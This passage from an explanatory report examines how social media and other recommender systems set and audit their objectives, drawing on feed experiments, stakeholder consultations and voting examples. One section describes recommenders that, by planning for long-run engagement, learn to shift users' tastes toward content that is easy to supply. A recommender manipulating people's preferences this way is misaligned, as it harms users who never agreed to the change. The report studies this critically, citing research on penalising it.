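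Participants then rated all the tweets from both sets in random order. They said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility to the author's opponents, and how it changed their feelings about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

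The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets it applies to | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Author expresses sadness | +0.22 | |
| Author expresses anxiety | +0.23 | |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 | |
| Tweet is partisan | | +0.24 |
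| Tweet is hostile to the other side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row is the most relevant to the argument from choice. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so their revealed preference was clearly for that feed. But they said they preferred its tweets only very slightly overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The errors were also systematic, because the ranking favoured angry and hostile tweets.

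The engagement-based feed made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since a platform that wants people to return has a reason to put them in a good mood. Anger instead rose more than twice as much as happiness, which weakens any defense of engagement based on the extra happiness.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly 20. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. There may have been few polite tweets from opponents to include, because the feed drew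 on only about 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement.

These findings cover one feed in early 2023, and X has since changed its ranking many times. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They may have tired of answering the same questions about 20 tweets, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks, and labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

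### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to test whether seeing angrier posts makes people angrier about politics.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*) moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the normal feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Neither their political knowledge nor their affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) changed significantly.

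Related experiments had similar results:

| Change to the feed | Measured effect on attitudes |
|---|---|
| Chronological order | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts | No significant change in polarisation |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | No measurable change on eight attitude measures |
| No political adverts for six weeks | No detectable change in knowledge, polarisation or turnout |

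The second result comes from Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The third comes from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which notes that only a small part of what Facebook users see is explicitly about politics or news, one possible reason why the effects in its experiment were so small. The last comes from *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

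One of the findings about content is less secure than it first looked. The researchers reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Meta's normal feed, which they used as their comparison, than in the chronological feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) note that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed around the election, some of them to reduce misinformation. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in that period, so the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference. They add that platforms could improve their feeds while researchers are watching and change them back later.

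The experiments changed only the participants' feeds. Their friends still saw the normal feed, and politicians and publishers still had the same reasons to write posts that did well in it. If engagement-based ranking makes public debate angrier by changing what people write, such an experiment would miss most of the effect.

Polarisation doesn't measure value to the user. Someone can waste an hour a day on a feed without changing their mind about anything. The null results are good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months doesn't make people less polarised, but they don't show that people valued the time they spent. Participants spent less time on the chronological feed, but according to Iyer they spent more on TikTok and YouTube, so they may have been looking for the same thing there.

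### Turning the algorithm on and off

A later experiment on X suggests that the effect of switching feeds depends on the direction of the switch. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, worked without X's cooperation and randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

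| Effect, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | No significant change |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |
| Life satisfaction and well-being | No significant change | No significant change |

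Among users who had been on the chronological feed, the algorithm raised engagement but did not detectably change well-being. If value means life satisfaction, this is mild evidence against measuring it by engagement. But seven weeks with a different feed may be too small a change to affect something so broad.

The algorithm also changed whom people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why turning off Meta's algorithms in 2020 had no political effect, since by then the algorithms might already have shaped whom people followed. This is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in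 ways the researchers could not measure, and may react more strongly to the same posts.

Other work on X also suggests caution about generalising. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Grabowicz, 2025) found more content from the far-right AfD in the default feed than from any other party. Engagement seemed to explain part of this, and unknown factors linked to party affiliation contributed too. An algorithmic feed may not always produce more engagement, either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a simulation based on who had recently retweeted whom, and found that a chronological feed would raise engagement in about a third of months. Neither switch in the X experiment affected polarisation, but feeds that researchers designed to reduce it have done so slightly, as in *The Prosocial Ranking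 Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

### Changing what people want

We have so far assumed that people's preferences are fixed. If a feed can change them, a system that maximises engagement over a long period can succeed either by finding what people like or by leading them to like what is easiest to supply.

A hypothetical user watches gardening videos for 10 minutes a day. They would watch celebrity gossip for only 6 minutes on the first day, but each day of gossip would increase their daily viewing of it by one minute, up to 16 minutes.

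| Period the system plans for | Gardening only | Gossip only |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 14 days | 140 minutes | 169 minutes |
| 30 days | 300 minutes | 425 minutes |

A system that planned one week ahead would show gardening, and one that planned two weeks ahead would show gossip, even if nobody had programmed it to change the user's taste. A survey at the end of the month might not reveal a problem, because by then the user might sincerely ask for gossip. An auditor would need to know what the user wanted beforehand and how similar users' tastes developed without the gossip.

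Researchers have studied this incentive mainly in simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, examines recommenders that plan for long-run engagement, which gives them an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. In the paper's simulations, a recommender could avoid manipulative behaviour and still generate engagement if its objective also included keeping preferences close to a path its designers considered safe. One candidate is how users' tastes would have changed without the recommender.

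The weakness of such simulations is that their results depend on the rules somebody writes for how simulated people change. In the gossip example, if each day added 0.2 minutes instead of one, gossip would yield only 267 minutes over 30 days, and the system would stay with gardening. Simulations can show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is among real people, who also get bored, talk to friends and delete apps.

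Planning further ahead can also improve a feed. It would have done so at YouTube, where the benefit of ranking tabloid-like videos lower took months to appear.

The X experiment is closer to real life, because it found that a feed can change people's opinions and whom they follow, and that the new follows continue to shape what they see. The researchers didn't test whether these changes made people easier to engage later, or whether that was why the algorithm promoted conservative activists. Some participants may simply have found accounts they were glad to know about. The rabbit holes in the Commission's case against TikTok are similarly hard to interpret, since a feed that fills up with one subject may be reflecting a user's interest, strengthening it, or both.

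### Which good should count?

Researchers can test whether engagement tracks value once they define value. Twitter's engagement-based feed did well in 2023 when value is defined as time on the site, but it did worse than a simple list of the newest tweets at showing political tweets that people say they want. Researchers could test other definitions in the same way, such as whether people are glad a day later that they spent the time.

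These tests don't show which definition an operator should adopt. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's reflective preferences are the real ones. That is reasonable, but someone could object that an evening of silly videos is a perfectly good evening, and that people regret it only because they think they ought to. Accurate records of what a person watched and whether they regretted it would not settle that disagreement.

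The simulated feed in the Twitter audit gave people more of what they asked for, which included hearing less from their political opponents. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one thinks a feed should respect its users' wishes or make sure citizens hear from the other side. Further testing narrowed the disagreement a little. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between tweets that a user wanted equally, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. Tests like this can sometimes show that two goals conflict less than people feared, but where a conflict remains, somebody has to decide how much each goal should count.

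Changing preferences are harder still, because the person's own judgement changes too. The gardener who came to love gossip and a teenager who came to love opera might both say they are happy with how their tastes developed. Most people would call the teenager's change education, but the difference between the two is hard to find in the engagement data. That difference depends on what one thinks of gossip and opera, whether the person knew what was happening, and whether they would have agreed to it at the start. An auditor can investigate the last two, for example by asking new users what they would like to be watching more of in a year and comparing their answers with what the feed later shows them.

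## What can a review by stakeholders settle?

Stakeholders are the people who have an interest in a system or feel its effects. An auditor who asks new users what they would like to be watching in a year is already consulting some of them, but many stakeholders never use the system. The owner of the restaurant in the false rumour has a stake in how a feed ranks posts, and parents have a stake in what a tutoring program counts as mastery.

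### Who has a stake?

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) divides a recommender's stakeholders into six groups. The table applies these groups to two invented systems.

| Group | Video site | School tutoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers, who receive the recommendations | Viewers | Students, and teachers who read the program's reports |
| Providers, who supply the items | Video creators | Authors of the exercises |
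| Upstream, who contribute to items indirectly | Songwriters whose music the videos use | Illustrators whose pictures the exercises use |
| Downstream, who feel the effects of consumers' choices | Viewers' families | Parents, and teachers in later years |
| System, which builds and runs the recommender | The company | The software's maker |
| Third parties, who have no direct contact with it | The restaurant owner | Education authorities |

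These groups can want incompatible things. A music service may earn more by favouring popular artists, which makes it harder for lesser-known ones to find listeners. Burke and colleagues note that platforms rarely discuss such conflicts in public. Spotify is a partial exception, because it discloses at the bottom of a help page that commercial considerations may influence its recommendations. Burke and colleagues also cite research in which practitioners had little leeway to consult widely, even when they thought it would be valuable.

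### What workshops reveal

Value-sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, is a method for identifying the human values a technology affects and taking them into account in its design. Designers work out who the stakeholders are and what each value means, ask people how they rank the values, and examine which features support or undermine them. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes fourteen techniques, including one for identifying indirect stakeholders, the people a technology affects although they don't use it.

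*D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* (Kompan, 2026) reports on a Slovak project that applied the method to an e-commerce company's recommender. Participants rated 31 values on a five-point scale. The researchers took each group's top ten and wrote scenarios in which those values conflicted. Company representatives, outside stakeholders and developers then discussed the scenarios in separate three-hour workshops. The researchers turned the discussions into norms, then requirements, then technical solutions. For example, the value of autonomy might lead to a norm that people should control what a shop infers about them, and then to a page where they can edit their profile.

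The groups had different priorities. Business staff emphasised the company's goals, outside stakeholders emphasised users and society, and developers preferred values that they could turn into technical features. In *Balancing Needs and Values*, van Es and Nguyen (2026) found a similar tendency at a Dutch online news platform, where journalists, editors and technical staff leaned towards features that served immediate business goals. They attribute this to practical constraints, not bad intentions. A value that is hard to compute can therefore be left out of the code even if everyone at the workshop supported it.

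The Slovak workshops produced a checklist of 23 solutions, which Kompan then applied to two live services.

| Service | Yes | No | N/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Martinus.sk, a Slovak bookshop | 5 | 11 | 7 |

Kompan notes that some items require non-public knowledge of the platform. Three of the items marked "N/A" for both services are among those an auditor would most want to verify: paid content that conflicts with users' interests, profiling based on sensitive information, and checks for groups at a disadvantage. The checklist also gives no weights, so a shop could satisfy every item and still have to decide how many sales to give up for more novelty. Workshops are good at finding concerns and the reasons behind them but rarely produce a number that a ranking formula can use.

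### How a food charity's stakeholders set a rule

Researchers can get closer to a formula by asking people to make many specific choices. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Employees called dispatchers chose each donation's recipient by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance.

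The researchers recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. The procedure took a year:

1. The researchers chose eight factors that stakeholders had raised in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the time since its last donation.
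2. Each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and picked one from each pair. A program learned a weight for each factor from these choices.
3. Participants who wanted to could also write their own scoring rule.
4. Participants tested both models against their answers to 50 new pairs and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.
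5. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and a weighted vote combined the rankings.

In step 2, the program assumed that a participant's value for a recipient is a weighted sum of its factors, β · x, plus some random noise. With suitable units, the chance of choosing recipient x over recipient y is

P(x over y) = Φ(β · x − β · y)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores one unit higher than y, the participant picks x about 84% of the time. The model has the same form as a feed's ranking formula, but its weights come from a person's considered choices instead of an engineer's experiments.

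Participants' answers could depend on how the researchers asked, and in two cases the difference was not an error that an auditor could correct. One staff member's written rule favoured poor areas, but her choices between pairs put more weight on travel time, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She kept the model based on her choices. A man from a recipient organisation kept his written rule, although it predicted only 76% of his new answers and his learned model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow principles.

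The vote used the Borda rule. Each model ranks the m possible recipients, giving m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The recipient with the most points overall comes first. All but one participant wanted the groups' influence to depend on their roles, so the researchers averaged the shares that participants proposed.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model |
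|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

One staff member therefore counted about five times as much as one person from a recipient organisation. Participants justified this by saying that staff knew the whole operation, but a different panel might have chosen other shares.

The researchers ran the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all.

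| Measure | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The fall in inequality is weak evidence for the value of participation, because choosing recipients at random produced an even lower index of 32. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since random choice would not favour them. The simulation didn't include an algorithm with weights chosen by experts, as they were at CK-12, so nobody knows whether stakeholders did better than experts would have. In practice a dispatcher would see the top twelve recommendations and make the final choice, so the results could differ.

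Some of the most useful results were about the stakeholders' beliefs. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. Staff also found that they disagreed about whether to favour mid-sized or larger organisations. A review can settle factual questions like these, and correcting a wrong answer may change a decision even if nobody's values change. *WeBuildAI* reports that most participants trusted the charity more afterwards, but that one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight staff gave to poverty and access to food.

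### Deliberation by a selected public

Citizens' assemblies and juries give participants more time to learn and argue before they judge. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers select members to reflect the wider population, let them hear and question information, and seat them in mixed groups to discuss it. Often only recommendations with more than 75% support go to policymakers. For *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) convened a jury of Brussels residents to discuss an AI system for distributing electricity during shortages.

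Ofcom, the British communications regulator, used a deliberative process with children while writing safety codes for online services. *Consulting children on protection of children online safety proposals*, published in April 2025, reports that 112 children aged 8 to 17 took part, 92 in workshops and 20 in interviews. They first answered a survey at home and watched a five-minute video, then discussed simplified versions of Ofcom's proposals, and sent final reflections a week or two later. Sixty-seven of the children discussed harmful content in feeds and search results.

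Most of them supported keeping harmful posts out of recommendations. Many objected to ranking such content lower instead, since people who keep scrolling would still reach it. Children of all ages said that blurred search results would make them curious, a prediction designers can test. Some older children wanted gradual access to difficult material instead of a single limit at 18, and one 17-year-old said the issue "isn't as black and white as I thought it was".

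Discussion can thus change opinions and uncover practical faults in a proposal. But Ofcom did not ask the children what a feed should maximise, so their support for filtering harmful posts is weak evidence of how they would weigh enjoyment, learning and time spent among the remaining posts.

### When majority votes form a cycle

Suppose a school district must choose the main objective of its mathematics software. The options are engagement (students keep practising), learning (the highest average exam score) and equal outcomes (the smallest gap between strong and weak students). Three groups share 100 votes.

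| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | Engagement | Learning | Equal outcomes |
| Teachers | 35 | Learning | Equal outcomes | Engagement |
| Parents | 25 | Equal outcomes | Engagement | Learning |

Engagement beats learning by 65 votes to 35 because students and parents both prefer it. Learning beats equal outcomes by 75 to 25. But equal outcomes beats engagement by 60 to 40, so every option loses to another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

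If the district votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result. Learning wins under the Borda rule, which avoids the cycle, with 110 points against 105 for engagement and 85 for equal outcomes. However, if the district drops the last-place option, equal outcomes, because no supplier offers it, engagement beats learning by 65 to 35 even though nobody's preferences have changed.

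The example shows that "the stakeholders' choice" can depend on the voting rule, the order of votes and the list of options, so an operator should set all three before seeing anyone's rankings. Each group's ranking is consistent, so the example doesn't show that any group is confused. It also doesn't show that cycles are common. At 412 Food Rescue, all the participants favoured poorer areas over richer ones and differed mainly over how much poverty should count. A vote can still be a fair way to decide, because people can accept a rule in advance knowing that another rule might give a different result.

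A vote on a single weight can't produce a cycle if each group likes a weight less the further it is from the group's favourite. Suppose three groups with equal votes choose CK-12's weight on second attempts, and their favourite values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Then 0.4 beats every alternative. For example, it gets the votes of the first two groups against 0.5 and those of the last two against 0.3. A district could therefore reduce the risk of a cycle by agreeing which two goals to trade off and then voting on a single weight, but it would still have to justify leaving out the third goal.

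### Objections to participation

Panels are often unrepresentative. At 412 Food Rescue, all but one of the participants were white, and none was a client who received the food. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for clients, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought they knew too little about the delivery process. Targeted recruitment can help. Ofcom used it to include children in care and children who had experienced harm online. How representative a panel needs to be depends on its purpose. Even one unusual child can reveal a real problem by explaining how to get round an age check, but a panel that sets a weight for everyone needs to be much more representative.

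Another complaint is that organisations consult people after making the important decisions. Ofcom had already drafted more than 40 measures when it approached the children, and it acknowledges that knowing who wrote the proposals may have influenced their answers. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues that the people a recommender is meant to benefit should help to set its objectives, choose its mechanisms and evaluate the results. Showing people a draft has some merit, because few of the children knew what content moderation was until a facilitator explained it. Designers can also involve people earlier. In *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (2026), researchers first asked teachers and students for ideas for a tool that pairs students in class, then asked them to judge how much control each group should have.

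The most serious objection is that participants usually cannot change the objective. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, argues that citizens' panels often lend legitimacy to choices that elites have already made, which some critics call "citizenwashing". *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultation brings no tangible results. Even a regulator may struggle to act on what it hears. CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (May 2026) reported that neither YouTube nor TikTok had committed to significant changes to reduce the harmful content that children see.

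An operator can answer this objection only by giving up some control. It could promise to adopt the result of a vote within limits it announces beforehand, or at least to publish a reason for each recommendation it rejects. Ireland makes a milder commitment to its citizens' assemblies, with a parliamentary committee reviewing their recommendations and reporting to the government. Without such a commitment, a review can still inform a decision, but the operator shouldn't present it as the stakeholders' consent.

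### What an auditor can verify about a review

An auditor can check whom the organisers consulted, what they showed people and what they altered as a result.

| Review | People consulted | Material shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak workshops (Kompan) | Company staff, outside stakeholders, developers | 31 values, an introduction to AI ethics, scenarios | A checklist of 23 solutions |
| 412 Food Rescue (Lee and colleagues) | 23 participants in four groups, no clients | Eight factors, random pairs, their own models | A matching rule, tested on past donations |
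| Children's consultation (Ofcom) | 112 children | A video and simplified proposals | Comments on draft codes, which Ofcom later made final |

To check the first point, auditors can compare the list of participants with a full list of stakeholders, and ask why anyone is missing and who dropped out. For the second, they need the exact wording and the options that organisers left out. Ofcom published its wording, so readers can see that the children discussed harmful content, not engagement. Recording when each idea came up also helps. In *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), educators described their own practice before seeing an example system, so the researchers could separate the educators' initial concerns from reactions to the example.

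The third point is the hardest to establish. Ofcom's *Protecting children from harms online* (2025), a summary of its final decisions, says that it reflected the children's views alongside those of companies and campaigners, but does not list any change that the children caused. The rules on recommenders became stricter, and Figueiredo (2025), in *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*, calls this one of the major changes from the draft. The children may have contributed to it, but so may anyone else who responded. A dated log that gave the reason for each change would help separate the children's influence from that of the other respondents.

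Where stakeholders set a formula, auditors can also test it. At 412 Food Rescue, auditors could run the stored models on past donations and check that the vote produces the recorded rankings. They could also give every group equal weight and see how often the recommendations change. If they rarely did, the staff's 46% share of the vote would matter less than it seems.

Auditors should also return some months later, because a platform could adopt all of a panel's weights and still decide which later changes to launch using a metric the panel never discussed.

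## How can an objective be set and audited when people disagree about it?

After a consultation, people may still defend different weights for good reasons, but the system has to put something first. Operators have five main ways to respond. They can change the weights on engagement, add other signals, set a limit on something harmful, let users choose between rankings, or favour posts that appeal to both sides of a political divide. Each involves a value judgement, though the judgement doesn't always appear as a number in the formula.

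### Three criteria for choosing weights

The most direct response is to change the weights. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli and colleagues judge each behaviour by three criteria. They imagine two posts competing for the top place, one of which the user would value more on reflection.

| Criterion | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How much more often users do it with the better post than with the worse one | Likes: 12% against 4%, a difference of 0.08. Clicks: 30% against 28%, a difference of 0.02 |
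| Noise | How much the system's predictions of it vary with the data the model happened to learn from | A model has seen millions of clicks but few survey answers, so it predicts clicks more reliably |
| Resistance to strategic behaviour | How much it costs producers to inflate it artificially | A misleading headline is a cheap way to get clicks |

In this model, the earlier rule of weighting each behaviour by its value divided by its noise is still best for users when producers respond strategically. Producers respond to a high weight on clicks by writing more misleading headlines, but two rivals with the same costs make the same effort, so the user sees them in the same order as before and their effort is wasted. Producers would be better off if the weights favoured behaviours that are hard to inflate, so the best weights for them can be very different from the best weights for users.

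This result depends on the rivals having equal costs. A content farm can probably produce misleading headlines more cheaply than a local newspaper, and if so, resistance to strategic behaviour would matter to users too.

Milli and colleagues tested their formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and scored the other five reactions by how closely they correlated with it. Each month they computed new weights and used them to rank the next month's links. The weights that allowed for noise produced more value by this standard than either Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored noise. They also reduced misinformation and favored links to better websites, although the formula included neither goal.

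The misinformation result is more convincing because fact-checkers supplied that measure independently. The value result holds only if "love" is a good standard, and an operator who chose a different standard would get different weights. The three criteria are therefore useful for working out weights once somebody has decided what counts as value.

Evidence about a single behaviour can also help set its weight. Ziv Epstein, who co-wrote a study of X, told 404 Media that replies are the kind of engagement in which people's values differ meaningfully from those in the post (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*). That is a reason to give replies less weight than X did in August 2026, when a reply counted as much as ten likes. A weight can also depend on a post's subject. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and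 shares to rank political posts higher in 2021.

### Adding signals other than engagement

If no set of engagement weights satisfies people, an operator can add other signals, most commonly quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it, and answers to survey questions about particular posts, such as "is this worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used survey answers in some form. Since few people answer surveys, platforms train models to predict what everyone else would say. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in actual answers.

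Facebook saw a delayed benefit from favouring quality, as YouTube did when it ranked tabloid-like videos lower. Facebook removed some quality scores, including ones that detected clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. People who disagree about whether to favour quality or engagement may therefore disagree less if they consider results over a longer period.

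Social scientists have developed measures of some contested values, and an operator can build these into a ranking. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Jia, Lam and colleagues did this with measures of anti-democratic attitudes. An established measure gives auditors something definite to check, but it doesn't show that a feed ought to promote the value it measures.

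### A limit is also a weight

Some people find it wrong to trade a serious harm against minutes of viewing. An operator can instead maximise engagement subject to a limit, for example that heated political posts make up no more than 20% of a feed. The limit still implies a weight on heated posts, even though the rule doesn't state one.

Suppose that the minutes a user spends on a feed each day depend on s, the share of heated posts:

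m(s) = 30 + 20s − 25s²

Without a limit, the operator would choose a share of 40%, which gives 34 minutes. With a limit of c, where c is below 40%, the operator goes right up to the limit. The operator would choose the same feed by maximising

m(s) − λs, with λ = 20 − 50c

Here λ is the weight on heated posts. It equals the slope of the curve at the limit, which is the rate at which viewing time would rise if the operator relaxed the limit slightly.

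| Limit on heated posts | Minutes per day | Weight that gives the same feed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 0 |
| 30% | 33.75 | 5 |
| 20% | 33 | 10 |
| 10% | 31.75 | 15 |

A weight of 10 means the operator will give up about six seconds of viewing per user per day to reduce the share of heated posts by one percentage point. Someone who sets the limit on heated posts at 20% instead of 19% has accepted roughly the same exchange, even if they say that no amount of viewing time could justify more heated posts.

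Limits and weights behave differently when conditions change. Suppose an election makes heated posts more engaging, so that the term 20s in the formula becomes 30s. A limit of 20% keeps the share at 20%, but the implied weight doubles from 10 to 20. A fixed weight of 10 lets the share rise to 40%. People who care most about how much heated content users see should therefore prefer a limit, and those who care most about how much engagement is given up to avoid it should prefer a weight.

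The match between limits and weights is exact here because each extra heated post adds less viewing time than the one before. If an operator can choose only among a few very different feeds, a limit may correspond to a range of weights, or to none. The operator still gives up some viewing time to stay within the limit, and auditors can estimate how much. Outsiders can check a limit more easily than a weight because they can count the heated posts in a sample of feeds, if everyone agrees on which posts are heated.

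### Letting users choose

An operator can also let users choose their own objectives instead of setting one for everybody. Cen and colleagues prefer this to a single legal standard, because such a standard would only move power from platforms to lawmakers. They also recommend other rules alongside user choice.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) built controls for this purpose. They used 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including achievement, caring and novelty. A language model labels the values each post expresses, users say how much of each value they want to see, and the system reorders their X feed accordingly. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the feed based on their values from X's normal one. They became less able to do this as they combined more values,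 although the decline levelled off.

The controls had a large effect. Across 188 reordered feeds, the average rank correlation with X's order was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But recognising a feed does not mean preferring it, and few people adjust such controls. For everyone else, the operator's default is the objective, and an auditor should examine it as closely as if the controls did not exist. User choice also does not help other people the feed affects, such as the restaurant owner in the earlier example of a false rumour.

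### Approval across political divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X uses it in Community Notes, where users write corrections to posts and the system favours notes that people with opposing views rate as helpful. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with politically diverse support tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to only one side.

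One simple method is to rate each post's appeal to each group from 1 to 5 and use the lower rating as its score. If Republicans would give a post 5 and Democrats 1, it scores 1. If both would give another post 3, it scores 3 and ranks higher, although the two posts have the same average rating.

With this approach, the operator doesn't have to decide which side is right, but someone still has to choose which divide to bridge. A feed that bridges Republicans and Democrats might do nothing about a conflict between landlords and tenants. It could also rank an accurate report of an injustice low if one side would prefer not to hear about it.

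### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of such alternatives is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose new rankings and had a panel of experts judge the entries. They tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the presidential election, a browser extension applied one of the five rankings to each participant's feeds on all three platforms, except in the control group, which kept the platforms' usual order.

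| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
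| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues equate this to about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Participants felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

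The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The paper acknowledges that it cannot explain this pattern. The title's claim about engagement fits X better than the other two platforms. Still, the increase on X shows that a platform's existing ranking does not always produce the most engagement possible.

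The participants' own experiences got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest that news about the other side may be depressing, and note that they had not tested the rankings on users beforehand.

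The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. The designers of Add News had meant it to increase news knowledge, but it reduced polarisation instead, so an auditor who inferred its purpose from its effects would have been wrong.

The evidence that the rankings reduced polarisation is moderate. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time if there were no real effects. The estimates for all five rankings point in the same direction, which supports the result. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. The extension did not apply to phones, where people do most of their browsing,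 so a platform that adopted these rankings might see larger effects, but nobody has tested this yet.

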